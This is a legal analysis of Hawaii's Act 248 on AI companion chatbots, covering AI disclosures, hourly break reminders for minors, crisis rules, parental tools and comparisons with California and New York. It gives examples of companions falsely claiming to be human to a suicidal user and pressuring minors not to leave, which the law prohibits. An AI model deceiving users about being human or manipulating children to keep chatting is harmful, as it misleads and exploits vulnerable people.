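For minors, a permanent label such as "You are chatting with AI" is enough for subsection (b). Unlike the adult notice, the label does not have to add that the companion is not human. If the companion is also realistic enough to trigger subsection (a), a careful operator would add "not a human" so that one label could satisfy both duties.

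### What "persistent" and "visible" require on a phone

The Act does not define "persistent" or "visible." In ordinary usage, they mean that the disclaimer stays and that the user can see it. The disclaimer must also be clear and conspicuous, because that requirement applies to both options in subsection (b).

Several common designs would fail. A line at the top of the conversation that scrolls away is not persistent, and neither is a banner that fades after five seconds or that the user can permanently dismiss. A label behind an information icon is not visible until the user taps the icon. A label at the bottom of the screen may disappear behind the keyboard whenever the user types. Tiny pale text in a fixed header is persistent and visible but probably not conspicuous.

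A line of readable text in a fixed header should comply. The operator also has to check places where a conversation continues without that header, such as lock-screen replies, floating chat windows and full-screen images or video of the character. A strict reading of "persistent" requires the label there too.

A badge that says only "AI" is riskier than a sentence telling users they are talking with AI. The badge is visible, but a 12-year-old may not realize that it describes the character, and software companies also put "AI" on many products that people use to talk with one another.

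### Products with nothing to see

The Act has no separate rule for voice-only companions, which have no screen to display a disclaimer, and its history contains little evidence that legislators considered this problem. The January bill expressly covered "aural communications". The final Act omits that phrase but leaves the option of a "visible" disclaimer unchanged.

A spoken statement is not "visible" in any normal sense of the word, however often the companion repeats it. The operator of a product that cannot display a label therefore has to use the timed-notice option for known minors, with a spoken notice at the start of each session. That operator probably cannot avoid the hourly break reminder, although the operator of an app with a screen can.

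The maker of a talking bear probably couldn't meet this duty by sewing a tag to its ear that reads "This toy is AI", even though the tag is persistent and a child can see it. The operator must clearly disclose the fact "to the user", and a five-year-old who can't read won't learn it from a tag. Nobody can read the tag in the dark either, when a child may well be talking to the bear. The 1981 advertising rules support this reading, because they require sellers to state the conditions of a spoken offer aloud.

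Many products fall in between. A teenager may talk to an AI companion through earphones while the phone, with the label on its screen, is in a pocket. The operator can argue that "visible" means capable of being seen. The state can answer that a label nobody is looking at does not clearly disclose anything. The Act doesn't settle this, so an operator that wants to be safe would give spoken notices whenever the conversation is spoken.

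A blind teenager will also miss a label unless the phone's screen reader announces it. Aloha Independent Living Hawaii, a disability organization, told the House judiciary committee that many disabled residents rely on conversational AI, and asked that people with disabilities be consulted on how the state carries out the law. The final text does not require such consultation.

### Passing as human during a crisis

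While a user "is seeking or receiving crisis intervention services for self-harm or suicide", subsection (c)(4) requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent the companion from making statements that would lead a reasonable person to think they are interacting with a human. The rule applies to users of every age, whether or not the operator has given them a notice.

The January bill had a broader rule, but it protected only known minors. It required reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from making any statement that would lead a reasonable person to think it was human, including explicit claims to be "sentient or human". In February testimony, the Attorney General's office warned that courts might see the rule as regulating speech by its content, which is presumptively unconstitutional, and that parts of it were too vague. The office recommended deleting the rule and proposed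 the crisis provision instead.

The Senate committees did both, and the Hawaii State Legislature's report on their changes mentions the constitutional concern. The House later added its clause on simultaneous disclosure for minors, but the conference committee removed it. As a result, the Act limits human-seeming statements in far fewer situations than the January bill did, but in those situations it protects adults as well as minors.

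The State Council on Mental Health, an advisory body, gave the House judiciary committee the best argument for special treatment. Its members recognized that a young person may understand at first that they are talking with a chatbot. As suicidal thoughts worsen, their judgment may change, and they may care less whether they are talking with a machine or a person as long as they get a response. A notice from earlier in the conversation may then do little good. The council based this on discussion among its members and cited no study, but the account is plausible and applies to adults as well.

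The Act does not make clear when the rule begins to apply. It defines "crisis intervention" as communication intended to provide immediate support to a user who is seeking help for, "referencing, or expressing" self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Under that definition, a companion's own sympathetic reply to a user who says she wants to die is crisis intervention, and the rule applies from that reply onward. But (c)(4) refers to crisis intervention "services", a word that was not in the Attorney General's proposal. An operator could argue that "services" means outside help, such as a hotline, and that the rule applies only once the user is seeking or receiving that help.

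The broader reading is more convincing. People in crisis often don't ask for a hotline, and the narrower reading would leave them unprotected when they confide only in the companion, the situation the council described.

Suppose a 30-year-old woman tells her AI companion that she is thinking of ending her life, and asks whether anyone is really there. The operator must try to prevent answers like "Yes, I'm a real person." "I went through this myself at your age" is almost as bad, because it implies a human past. The companion can say "I'm an AI, but I want to help you reach someone now," and the Act does not require it to become cold or end the conversation.

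"Reasonable measures" need not prevent every failure. An operator that tests its companion on such conversations and corrects the failures it finds has a good defense if one bad answer gets through. An operator has almost no defense if it programs its characters never to admit to being AI, even in a crisis.

Some states have broader rules. Tobey and colleagues found that Washington requires providers to prevent chatbots from expressly claiming to be human to any user, and that several other states require this only for minors. Under Act 248, a companion does not break (c)(4) by telling a 15-year-old during an ordinary conversation that it is human. The operator's main duty is still to make sure the child has been told that the companion is AI.

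## The hourly break reminder for minors

Act 248 requires hourly break reminders for minors only if the operator chooses timed notices over a permanent label. Subsection (b) of the Hawaii State Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act* (2026) allows either option for users the operator knows are minors. An operator that chooses timed notices must tell these users they are talking with AI at the start of each session and remind them to take a break at least once an hour. The Act does not require reminders for adults.

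### Whether a permanent label is enough

On an ordinary reading, a company that keeps "You are chatting with AI" in view above every known minor's chat has complied even if it never suggests a break, because the Act joins the permanent label and the timed notices with "or".

The rest of the sentence supports the company's reading. The drafters put "both" before the two timed notices, which marks them as the things an operator has to combine. If they had wanted to require a label as well, they could have written one list of three. Requiring all three would also make the notice at the start of a session redundant, since a label that is always in view is already there when the session begins. Courts try to avoid readings that leave part of a statute with no effect.

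Hawaii's courts may also look at earlier versions of a law. The first Senate draft (Hawaii State Legislature, 2026) and the last House draft (Hawaii State Legislature, *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act*, 2026) both joined the same two options with "or". The conference negotiators kept the "or" when they cut the provision's interval from three hours to one.

The state's best argument is about the Act's purpose. In the findings, lawmakers object to design features "intended to increase engagement time", and a label does not address that time. Representative Scot Matayoshi, who co-chaired the conference committee, similarly said that AI can take advantage of children by keeping them in intimate conversations, as reported in *Hawaiʻi expected to regulate AI being used by children* (Mizuo, 2026). The governor's office credited the Act with guidelines against "addictive software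 patterns targeted at minors" in *Governor Green Signs Legislation to Support Kūpuna Care and Strengthen AI Protections* (Office of the Governor of Hawaiʻi, 2026). If lawmakers were worried about children spending whole evenings with a chatbot, it is odd that they let every company skip the only message about taking a break.

The state could also cite the Hawaii State Legislature's conference report and Mizuo's news story from the day of the final vote. Both leave out the label option. Mizuo wrote that minors would have to get the disclaimer both at the start of a session and every hour.

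These descriptions are weak evidence, because people described the bill loosely throughout. In March, Jack Lewin, the head of the state's health planning agency, praised its "hourly reminders" in testimony to the Hawaii State Legislature, although the draft before the committee had a three-hour interval. Mizuo's story also reported that users would be able to sue operators, but the Act creates no such right. The conference report deserves more weight, since the negotiators adopted it. But the relevant item explains the change from three hours to one, so there was no particular need to mention an alternative that stayed the same. The descriptions suggest that some officials expected minors to get reminders, but they don't show that anyone considered the label option and decided that it was not enough.

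The state could argue that "or" means "and" here, because section 1-18 of the Hawaii Revised Statutes allows that reading. However, the section also allows "or" to mean "and/or", which would let an operator use one option or both, so the label would still be enough. The state's argument works only if "or" means "and" alone. That reading is harder to defend because of section 1-14, *Words have usual meaning*, under which courts are to prefer the "most known and usual" sense of a word over strict grammar. A parent who heard that companies must post a label or send hourly reminders would understand that companies have a choice.

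Subsection (d)'s protections against overuse also weaken the argument from purpose, because they still apply to a known minor who sees only a label.

The company's reading is therefore much stronger, and an operator that shows a compliant permanent label can probably omit break reminders. But this remains a prediction until a court rules or the state's enforcers, the Attorney General and the Office of Consumer Protection, take a public position. An operator that wants to avoid that risk can show the label and send the reminders too.

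Subsection (b) doesn't require an operator to make the same choice for every user or device. A company could put a label on its phone app and use timed notices on a speaker without a screen. But it can't comply by partly following each option. A label that disappears after the first hour is not persistent, and an AI notice at the start of the session doesn't make up for a missing hourly message.

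### What the hourly message must say

The hourly message must suggest a break and state that the conversation is "artificially generated and not with a human". The Act gives no model wording, but a message like this should satisfy both requirements: "You've been chatting for an hour. Take a break! AI is generating this conversation, and you're not talking with a person."

The hourly reminder must mention both taking a break and the fact that the minor is talking with AI. "Remember, I'm an AI" is therefore a breach because it leaves out the break. "Time to stretch your legs" is also a breach, since it doesn't mention AI, and "You have been chatting for 60 minutes" mentions neither. The notice at the start of a session need not mention a break, and if it doesn't, an operator cannot comply by repeating it every hour.

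The message must be clear and conspicuous, like every disclosure in subsection (b). The Act doesn't prevent the companion from delivering it in character, but if a pirate character tells a 12-year-old to drop anchor and rest a while, the child may think this is part of the story. A separate message in plain words avoids the problem. The operator of a voice-only product should assume that it has to speak the reminder, because although the Act describes the reminder as "appearing", which suggests a screen, the word can also mean "occurring".

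The law requires very little beyond the message itself. The operator does not have to stop the chat, make the user tap a button, impose a waiting period or tell a parent. It can use the same wording for every reminder. If a minor ignores them all and keeps chatting, the operator has still done what subsection (b) requires.

### How to count the hour

"At least once per hour" most naturally means that no more than 60 minutes may pass without a reminder, though an operator can send them more often. A company could argue that it needs only one reminder in each hour of the conversation. In a chat that starts at 4:00, it might then send one at 4:01 and the next at 5:59, almost two hours apart. That argument fits the words, but a court would probably reject it because reminding a minor to take a break after one minute defeats their purpose.

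Counting the hours is harder when the user stops and comes back. The hourly duty applies "in a continuous AI companion interaction", but the Act defines neither "continuous" nor "session". In everyday speech, a continuous activity can include short breaks. Someone who was on his phone continuously from dinner until bedtime may still have put it down a few times. A stricter, literal reading might exclude any conversation with a gap in it, and every chat has gaps because people stop to read and think.

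A long enough gap must end the interaction. A girl who chats before school and again at night has had two conversations, and it makes no sense to count the school day as part of one. Resetting the clock after a real pause also fits the purpose of the reminder, because the user has already taken a break. Pauses of roughly five to thirty minutes are harder to classify, and the Act sets no cutoff. If very short pauses reset the clock, a boy who fetches a snack every 50 minutes could talk with his AI companion all evening and never see a reminder.

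A pause may also start a new session without resetting the hourly timer. The legislature used "session" for the opening notice and "continuous" interaction for the reminder, and courts often assume that different words in the same provision have different meanings. An operator can allow for this by showing a new AI notice when the user returns after a short gap, without restarting the timer.

It is similarly unclear whether idle time counts as part of the interaction. An app may stay open for twenty minutes while its user eats dinner. The operator can see that no messages arrived, but it usually can't tell whether the user left or was rereading the conversation. Counting the time is the cautious choice, since at worst the reminder comes a little early.

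Switching characters should not restart the hour, because the definition of an AI companion probably covers the whole app, not each character. A girl who talks with a vampire for 50 minutes and then with a detective for 50 minutes has probably had one continuous interaction with one AI companion. The definition depends on a simulated relationship, so an operator could argue that each character simulates a separate one. But then users could avoid the reminders just by using a roleplay app normally.

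Switching devices should not matter either. The operator owes the duty to an account holder, so the time should follow the account from phone to laptop. An operator that runs a separate timer on each device could miss the deadline even though its servers recorded a single conversation. Switching to another company's product is different, because each operator is responsible only for its own companion and nothing in the Act requires companies to add up a teenager's time across apps. A teenager who alternates every 45 minutes between companions from two companies may never be due a reminder from either, if the time away is long enough to break the interaction.

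### One afternoon under each rule

Suppose a known minor, aged 15, chats with a companion from 4:00 to 7:20 pm, with a gap from 5:30 to 5:42. The table shows the reminders the operator must send. It assumes that reminders may be no more than one interval apart and that the operator sends each one at the last permitted moment. The three-hour interval comes from the last House draft and is not the law.

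| Rule | AI notice | Break reminders due |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent label | In view throughout | None |
| Hourly reminders, gap ignored | 4:00 | By 5:00, 6:00 and 7:00 |
| Hourly reminders, gap starts a new session and resets the clock | 4:00 and 5:42 | By 5:00 and 6:42 |
| Three-hour interval, gap ignored | 4:00 | By 7:00 |
| Three-hour interval, gap starts a new session and resets the clock | 4:00 and 5:42 | None |

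The choice between the label and the timed notices makes the largest difference under the current law. A teenager would get three reminders from one lawful product and none from another during an identical conversation.

With an hourly interval, the twelve-minute gap removes one of the teenager's three reminders. With a three-hour interval, it would have removed the only one, because the teenager chatted for just 90 minutes before the gap and 98 minutes after it. By shortening the interval, the negotiators made the missing definition of "continuous" much less important, whether or not they intended to.

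An operator unsure how to treat the gap could show an AI notice at 5:42 and still send reminders by 5:00, 6:00 and 7:00. This satisfies both hourly rules in the table, since the 6:00 reminder also falls within an hour of the teenager's return.

### The ban on discouraging users from leaving

Under subsection (d)(2), an operator must not let a companion generate output "to discourage disengagement" by a known minor, whichever notice option the operator chooses.

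The Act's ban on pressuring minors to stay can apply as soon as a break reminder appears. If the app tells a 15-year-old to take a break and she writes that she should do her homework, the companion may reply, "Good luck, talk to you later." The Act forbids replies such as "Please don't leave me alone again" or "Ignore that pop-up, we were having fun." Even if her app has only a permanent label instead of pop-up reminders, the companion can't beg her to stay.

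The final rule is stricter than the one it replaced. The last House draft required only "reasonable measures" against manipulative techniques, such as simulated exclusivity or "pressure to continue interacting". The conference committee deleted that provision and wrote that an operator shall "not allow" the output. This is a larger change than the clarification the committee described. The Act's next paragraph, on sexual content, still requires only reasonable measures, so the legislature evidently knew the difference. The ban on unpredictable rewards applies only where the operator intends to increase engagement, while the ban on discouraging users from leaving does not mention intent.

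A strict reading would make one bad sentence a breach, even if the company had tested its product carefully. That is a heavy burden when nobody can fully predict the product's output. The company's best defense is to argue that an operator does not "allow" something that it has worked hard to prevent and stops as soon as it finds out. This argument is reasonable, but the contrast between "allow" and "reasonable measures" counts against it.

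The rule is also narrower than the one it replaced, because it no longer covers techniques that foster emotional dependency in general. In testimony to the Hawaii State Legislature, Mick Tobin suggested borrowing a longer list from Washington's bill. That list included simulated loneliness or guilt when a user wants to end a conversation, and statements meant to discourage breaks. Hawaii's one-sentence rule should cover both. But Washington's list also included excessive praise, attempts to isolate the user from family or friends, and appeals for gifts to maintain the relationship. Under Hawaii's rule, an AI companion can praise a 13-year-old excessively as long as the praise isn't a way of keeping her in the chat.

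Many cases will be harder to judge. Tobin gave the example of a companion that promises to show a child something special, but only if the child keeps talking. The promise sounds generous but discourages leaving. Another example was a companion that asks where the user was yesterday and says it had been waiting. This cannot have prolonged yesterday's conversation, but it may make the user reluctant to stay away tomorrow. An enforcer could say it discourages disengagement, and a company could answer that it was only a greeting. A chatbot that ends every reply with a question is probably allowed, because inviting someone to continue is different from making it harder to stop.

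The last House draft had exceptions for generic politeness and encouragement and for safety-oriented responses, but the conference committee removed both. Losing the politeness exception matters little, because nobody is likely to treat "It was nice talking with you" as a violation. The removal of the safety exception could matter, though. Suppose a 16-year-old writes that he wants to die and then says goodbye. A companion that answers "Please stay with me while you call this hotline" is literally discouraging him from leaving. A court would almost certainly not punish that answer, because the Act requires the operator to try to refer him to crisis services. Still, the operator can reduce the risk by having the companion urge him to contact a person rather than stay in the chat.

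### Screen-time tools

Subsection (d)(4) requires operators to offer known minors and their parents and guardians tools "to manage the user's screen time and account settings". Tobey and colleagues found that ten of the twelve states impose extra duties for minors, which generally include giving parents similar tools to manage screen time and privacy settings.

Hawaii's final wording on parental tools came after the last House draft. That draft required tools for privacy and account settings but did not mention screen time, and operators had to offer the tools to parents only "as appropriate based on relevant risks". In March, Google had asked the House consumer protection committee for tools to manage "screen time and account settings", in a sentence almost identical to the one that became law. The final wording gave every parent of a known minor access to the tools and added control over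 screen time, but it no longer expressly mentioned privacy.

The Act does not specify which tools are enough. A page that reports how many hours a child spent chatting probably isn't, because it doesn't let a parent limit those hours. A daily limit or a bedtime cutoff better fits the word "manage". It is also unclear whose decision prevails when a parent and child disagree. The tools must be available to both, and if a 16-year-old can cancel the limit her mother set, her mother has little control over her time. An operator could solve this by letting the teenager set a stricter limit but not a looser one.

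According to the conference report, operators must make the tools available "automatically", but that word does not appear in the Act. Even if a court used the report to interpret the duty, automatic availability would mean only that families don't have to ask for the tools. The Act does not require a default time limit or require operators to tell parents that the tools exist. Tobin warned legislators that children can easily ignore disclosures and avoid parental tools. This is a particular problem when a child uses a companion in secret, because a parent who has never heard of the app won't look for its settings.

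The tools can do more than the break reminder when a family uses them. If the 15-year-old's mother had set a daily limit of two hours of active chat, and the app had enforced it, the conversation that began at 4:00 would have ended at 6:12.

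## How Hawaii settled on one hour, and what other states require

Hawaii's bill began with hourly break reminders in January 2026, switched to three-hour reminders in February, and went back to hourly ones at the end of April. Google asked for the change to three hours, and senators made it. The negotiators who restored the hourly interval gave no reason. In every version, operators could instead keep a permanent label on the screen, so the interval mattered only to companies that chose timed notices.

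### From one hour to three

Hawaii's January bill called for a reminder "at least every hour". Its wording closely resembles that of Senate Bill 243, the California law on companion chatbots that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, that law's reminder tells a known minor to take a break and that the chatbot is "artificially generated and not human". Hawaii's bill used the same five words to describe the conversation. Its drafters probably started from California's text, then made it stricter by cutting the interval from three hours to one and much looser by adding the permanent label as an alternative.

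Six witnesses sent written testimony for the Senate hearing on 10 February, and two of them mentioned the interval. Jack Lewin of the state's health planning agency praised the hourly reminders as one of several measures against addiction-like behavior. Google supported the bill but asked senators to change "every hour" to "every three hours". It said in one sentence that three hours would match existing law in California and New York and avoid "an unworkable patchwork of laws across the 50 states". Neither Lewin nor Google offered evidence about how often a reminder should appear.

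The two Senate committees sided with Google. In their report to the Hawaii State Legislature, they list the new interval first among the amendments and call it a clarification, although it is three times the old one. They wrote that amendments were necessary to bring the bill "into parity with other states that have adopted similar laws". They gave this reason for the amendments as a group and did not name the states, but they presumably meant the two in Google's letter.

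The longer interval brought Hawaii's rule only partly into line with the other states' laws. California requires break reminders for known minors, New York requires periodic notices for everyone, and neither state accepts a permanent label as a substitute. To match either law, the committees would also have had to remove Hawaii's label option. Google asked only for the longer interval, and the bill that left the committees was looser than both of the laws it was supposed to match.

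In February, the committees granted six of Google's eight requests, at least in substance. Besides lengthening the interval, they removed a duplicative rule on suicide content, two notices that Google found unclear, guest users, and the words about integrated systems, and they postponed the compliance date. They also revised the paragraph on parental tools, which Google wanted to amend, but they refused to delete the clause that made violations an unfair or deceptive practice.

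This record does not show that Google had special access. The same committees accepted nearly everything the Attorney General's office proposed and most of what the Office of Consumer Protection wanted. They seem to have been willing to take detailed suggestions from anyone, and only Google had made one about the interval.

HB 2502, a House bill with much the same contents, did not advance after 11 February, and Civil Beat's *HB 2502* (2026) lists it as failed. That left SB 3001 and its rival, HB 1782, as the main proposals on chatbots and children.

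### The House keeps three hours

All three House drafts, including the Hawaii State Legislature's *SB3001 HD1* (2026) and *SB3001 HD2* (2026), kept the permanent label and the longer interval of "at least every three hours." The House judiciary committee did not discuss the interval in its report.

There was little pressure to reopen the question of how often reminders should appear. The Young People's Alliance and the Transparency Coalition, two of the bill's most persistent critics, concentrated on the knowledge standard and families' right to sue, and did not ask the judiciary committee for a shorter interval in April. Imua Alliance, a Hawaii group that works against sexual exploitation, called break reminders for minors a sensible protection but did not say how frequent they should be. Google had already won the three-hour interval it wanted and did not raise the subject again.

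House members focused instead on the companion's behavior, adding limits on manipulative engagement techniques that the conference committee later deleted. Mick Tobin of the Young People's Alliance told the judiciary committee that his group had secured these limits at the previous House hearing, using language from HB 1782 and from a Washington bill that had since become law. The Hawaii Department of the Attorney General supported the bill's purpose and saw a strong government interest in protecting minors from manipulative design. It proposed definitions of terms such as "emotional dependency", and the committee added them.

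Tobin also told the committee that SB 3001 was probably the work of "Big Tech lobbyists", because identical text was appearing in bills across the country. Shared text is evidence of a common source, but legislators often copy one another's bills, and a common source need not be a company. Google probably didn't write the January bill, because it asked for eight changes two and a half weeks later, starting with the one-hour interval. Another company or a trade group could still have supplied the draft.

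In April, Google again supported the bill and asked the committee to delete the paragraph containing the House's limits on manipulation, replace the parental-tools provision with one about screen time, and restore the exemptions for certain kinds of chatbot. Its letter arrived late, with a stamp warning that the committee might not consider it. The committee made none of the three changes.

### The return to one hour

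In conference, the negotiators accepted most of Google's April requests but rejected the three-hour interval. They deleted nearly all of the paragraph Google wanted removed, but kept a clause about urging minors to engage in sexually explicit conduct. The Act's sentence on screen-time tools also follows Google's proposal almost word for word. The negotiators did not restore the exemptions.

Other changes went against the company. Reminders became hourly again. The negotiators also added the ban on output that discourages minors from leaving, and they made the Act effective on approval, whereas the last House draft would have postponed the operators' duties until July 2027.

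The negotiators changed only how often disclosures to known minors were required, from every three hours to every hour. The three-hour rule in the last House draft already covered only known minors, as the January bill had. The conference report to the Hawaii State Legislature is misleading because it says the negotiators replaced a rule requiring disclosures "to a user" every three hours with one requiring them hourly for known minors. That wording suggests that the House had wanted notices for everyone and that the negotiators gave up the wider audience for a shorter interval.

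The report gives no reason for the change. It cites no research on break reminders and does not explain why matching other states no longer mattered. The omission is more striking because Senators Jarrett Keohokalole and Brandon Elefante, who chaired the committees that chose three hours in February, were also among the leaders of the Senate's side in conference.

The one-hour interval may have been part of a compromise. Negotiators replaced broad limits on manipulative design, which had worried industry, with two short, concrete rules: a reminder every hour and a ban on pressuring users to stay. In the findings they added to the Act, they criticized features that increase the time children spend with a product, which fits this explanation. The findings also describe the March verdict against Meta, which may have made senators less interested in following other states' weaker intervals. The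 committee reports don't confirm either explanation, and the senators may simply have preferred their original number.

The negotiators did not restore the January wording exactly. The first bill said "at least every hour", while the Act says "at least once per hour". The new phrase slightly strengthens the argument that one reminder at any point in each hour is enough. The report does not mention it, so the change was probably stylistic.

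### House Bill 1782

HB 1782 would have required a different kind of notice for minors. Its last version, Hawaii State Legislature's *Relating to Artificial Intelligence for the Protection of Minors* (2026), would have required companies to tell users they knew were minors that they were interacting with AI and "not a human being", both at the start of each session and at least every three hours after that. The notice would not have had to mention a break, and companies could not have used a permanent label instead of repeating it.

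It would also have had to use "clear, age-appropriate language" and present the notice so that a minor would be likely to notice and understand it. Act 248 has no equivalent requirement. A label that a 17-year-old understands may mean little to an 8-year-old, and under the Act an enforcer would have to argue that point from the words "clearly and conspicuously".

Tobin regarded HB 1782, which the youth advocates preferred, as the stronger bill, and in most respects it was. The last House draft included a right for injured people to sue, which the Senate later removed, and would have required companies to check users' ages in some circumstances. But its rule on breaks was weaker than Act 248's timed-notice option, because it would have let a child talk for nearly three hours without an interruption.

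HB 1782 and SB 3001 reached the final stage of the session together. Civil Beat's *HB 1782* (2026) lists the House bill as failed. Its last recorded action was on 23 April, when the Senate and House were naming negotiators. The two chambers agreed on SB 3001 six days later.

Act 248 keeps HB 1782's findings about simulated emotions, engagement time and children's mistaken beliefs almost word for word. The negotiators left out a passage that praised AI's benefits and disclaimed any intent to regulate general-purpose tools.

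The ban on discouraging users from leaving probably came from HB 1782 too. In their version of that bill, senators had already replaced the House's language on manipulative techniques with a narrower rule against "personalized outputs to discourage disengagement". The rule covered only personalized outputs, only after the user expressed an intention to stop, and only if the company knowingly allowed them. SB 3001's negotiators also replaced the language on manipulative techniques with a rule against discouraging disengagement, but they dropped all three qualifications. Act 248 therefore prohibits a companion from begging a child to stay even if the child has not expressed an intention to stop, which HB 1782 would have allowed.

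Act 248 also omits a rule in HB 1782 that would have prohibited a company from knowingly letting a companion give minors the impression that it had independent emotions, consciousness or an attachment to them.

### Notice rules in other states

The table compares the notice rules in the three state laws in force (Hawaii, New York and California) and adds the last version of HB 1782. California's row gives the 2025 wording of SB 243, before the September 2026 amendments.

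| Law | Who gets notices | Interval | Must it suggest a break? | Permanent label instead? | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hawaii, Act 248** | Known minors; anyone else only if a reasonable person would think the companion human | Known minors: each session and at least once per hour; others: none set | Yes, for known minors under the timed-notice option | Yes | 14 July 2026 |
| **New York, 2025 law** | All users | Start of an interaction, but no more than once a day; then at least every three hours | No | No | 5 November 2025 |
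| **California, SB 243** | Known minors; anyone else only if a reasonable person would think the chatbot human | Known minors: at least every three hours; others: none set | Yes, for known minors | No | 1 January 2026 |
| **Hawaii, HB 1782** | Known minors | Each session and at least every three hours | No | No | Failed |

New York's rule is the simplest. New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) requires an operator to tell every user, "either verbally or in writing", that they are not communicating with a human. The operator doesn't need to know the user's age or consider whether the companion seems real, so even a cartoon robot's operator must give the notice. The wording also makes it clear that a product without a screen can give the notice aloud, which Hawaii's lawmakers left to interpretation.

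New York's notice does not have to mention a break or use the words "artificial intelligence". New York also requires the notice at the start of an interaction only once a day, so a teenager who opens an app six times in a day may see it once. In Hawaii, a known minor under the timed-notice option sees an AI notice at the start of each new session.

California's law is much closer to Hawaii's. *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster, contrasts California's special duties toward known minors with New York's single set of rules for all users. For adults, California applies the same kind of reasonable-person test that Hawaii later adopted. An operator must tell known minors that they are dealing with AI and send them the three-hour reminder. The California Legislature introduced these duties with the words "all of the following",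 so an operator must meet both.

California's text requires the reminder "by default", which suggests that an operator must turn it on for every known minor but may let someone turn it off later. The statute's sentence does not specify who. If a 13-year-old can disable the reminder in the app's settings, the rule is much weaker than it looks. Hawaii's timed-notice option has no such phrase, so an operator that relies on that option should not offer a way to turn off the hourly message.

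Lawmakers also had little experience to draw on. When Google asked Hawaii on 10 February to follow California and New York, New York's law had been in force for about three months and California's for less than six weeks, according to the effective dates LexBlog reports. That was too soon for either state to know whether three hours was a good choice.

The other nine state laws on companion chatbots are due to take effect in 2027, in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. The twelve laws differ on when notices should appear. Tobey and colleagues found that some require a notice when a conversation begins, and others require one that recurs or stays in view during a long conversation. Several have stricter notice rules for minors. Only New York and Rhode Island impose no stricter duties of any kind when a user is a minor.

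The laws also differ in which products must carry a notice. Tobey and colleagues wrote that Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any chatbot that simulates human conversation, with exceptions for business and narrow uses. A general assistant that falls outside Act 248 because it does not simulate a relationship may therefore have to give notices in those states. This difference could affect far more conversations than shortening the interval between notices from three hours to one.

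### The new laws in California and New York

Both of the states that Hawaii's senators had wanted to match passed further laws in the fall of 2026.

California's SB 1119 became law on 10 September. The state Senate had earlier passed it 39 to 0, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). The chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) adds a chapter on children's safety and amends section 22602 of the state's Business and Professions Code. That section contains both the notice for people who might be misled and the break reminder for minors, so an operator should check the amended version before relying on the wording of SB 243.

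*New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) describes what appears to be the same California law. Developers must assess the risks their chatbots pose to children, show how they tried to eliminate those risks, and undergo an independent audit. These duties require a company to examine the whole product, while a notice rule only requires it to add a message.

New York went further with Senate Bill 9051B, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October and which takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lists twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature that operators may not provide to minors. A companion may not suggest that it is human, alive or able to feel human emotions, or imply that it has a personal relationship with the user. It also may not make emotional appeals, flatter, or use personal matters that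 the user mentioned in an earlier session or more than twelve hours before.

New York's new law sets no interval for notices and expressly leaves the 2025 law in place, so the three-hour notice still applies. But the notice will matter much less for children, because the new law bans certain features for minors. One is asking "unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions" that go beyond a direct response to the user. Hawaii defines an AI companion in nearly the same words, so on the ordinary reading of that definition, every product covered by Act 248 does something New York will forbid with minors. From January, a company could lawfully offer such a companion to a 15-year-old in Hawaii with a permanent label, but no label would make that lawful in New York.

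New York also took a different approach to age. An operator may offer the restricted features only after using an approved method to determine that the user is not a minor, so it cannot avoid the restrictions by not asking users' ages. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, reported that operators must offer more than one method, including one that does not rely on a government ID, and must delete the age data afterward. Hawaii's legislature rejected compulsory age checks partly to keep companies from collecting identity documents. New York's law addresses that concern while still requiring age checks, although adults who want the restricted features must go through one too.

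### Where Hawaii is stricter and where it is looser

Hawaii's timed-notice option is stricter than the 2025 laws of New York and California for medium-length conversations. Suppose a 14-year-old whose age the operator knows talks with her AI companion for two and a half hours without stopping. In Hawaii, she gets an AI notice at the start and two break reminders, the second by the end of the second hour. In California, the operator must tell her that she is talking with AI, but the conversation ends before the first break reminder is due. In New York, she gets an AI notice at the start if she has not already seen it that day, and no further notice during the conversation.

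If the operator in Hawaii uses a permanent label instead, the girl there is interrupted less in longer conversations than the other two girls. After three and a half hours, the girl in California must have received a reminder to take a break, and the girl in New York a second message that she isn't talking with a human. The girl in Hawaii has seen only the label, which doesn't suggest that she stop, though it has been in view the whole time, which neither of the other states requires.

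Hawaii and California require the fewest notices for adults. If a 50-year-old talks for seven hours with a companion that is plainly software, neither state requires any notice. New York requires one at the start and two more by the end of the sixth hour. Its lawmakers evidently thought that adults could also lose track of what they were talking with, or at least that a reminder would do them no harm.

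The same difference affects teenagers who hide their age. If the 14-year-old registered as a 20-year-old and the company has no other evidence of her age, neither Hawaii's nor California's rules for minors apply. New York's notice still reaches her because it goes to everyone. The best argument for universal notices is that they protect children without requiring a company to identify them. Many adults will see messages they don't need, but one at the start of the day and another every three hours is not a heavy burden.

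Hawaii's knowledge standard is somewhat broader than California's. SB 243 referred to a user the operator "knows" is a minor, while Act 248 also applies when it is reasonably certain that the user is a minor. A company with strong but incomplete evidence of a child's age would find it harder to deny its duty in Hawaii.

### Uniform rules or shorter intervals

The main argument for uniformity is the cost of complying with many laws at once. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states and describes an "increasingly fragmented compliance landscape". A company that offers one app nationwide may have to find out where each user is, decide which state's definitions apply, and keep up with amendments. Large companies can pay lawyers to do this. A startup with five employees may leave a state or, more likely, ignore its law.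 Users also benefit if the same message means the same thing everywhere.

These are serious arguments, but they give little support to Google's request for three hours. All three laws set only a minimum frequency for reminders. An operator that sends hourly reminders in Hawaii can legally do the same in California, where the law requires them "at least" every three hours. Laws form an unworkable patchwork when one state requires what another forbids, or when definitions differ so much that a company cannot tell which rules apply to it. Different reminder intervals are among the easiest differences for a company to handle.

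Hawaii's label option weakens the objection further, because a company can avoid the hourly timer by showing a permanent label to known minors in Hawaii. It can keep its three-hour timer for the other two states, though it then has to maintain two designs.

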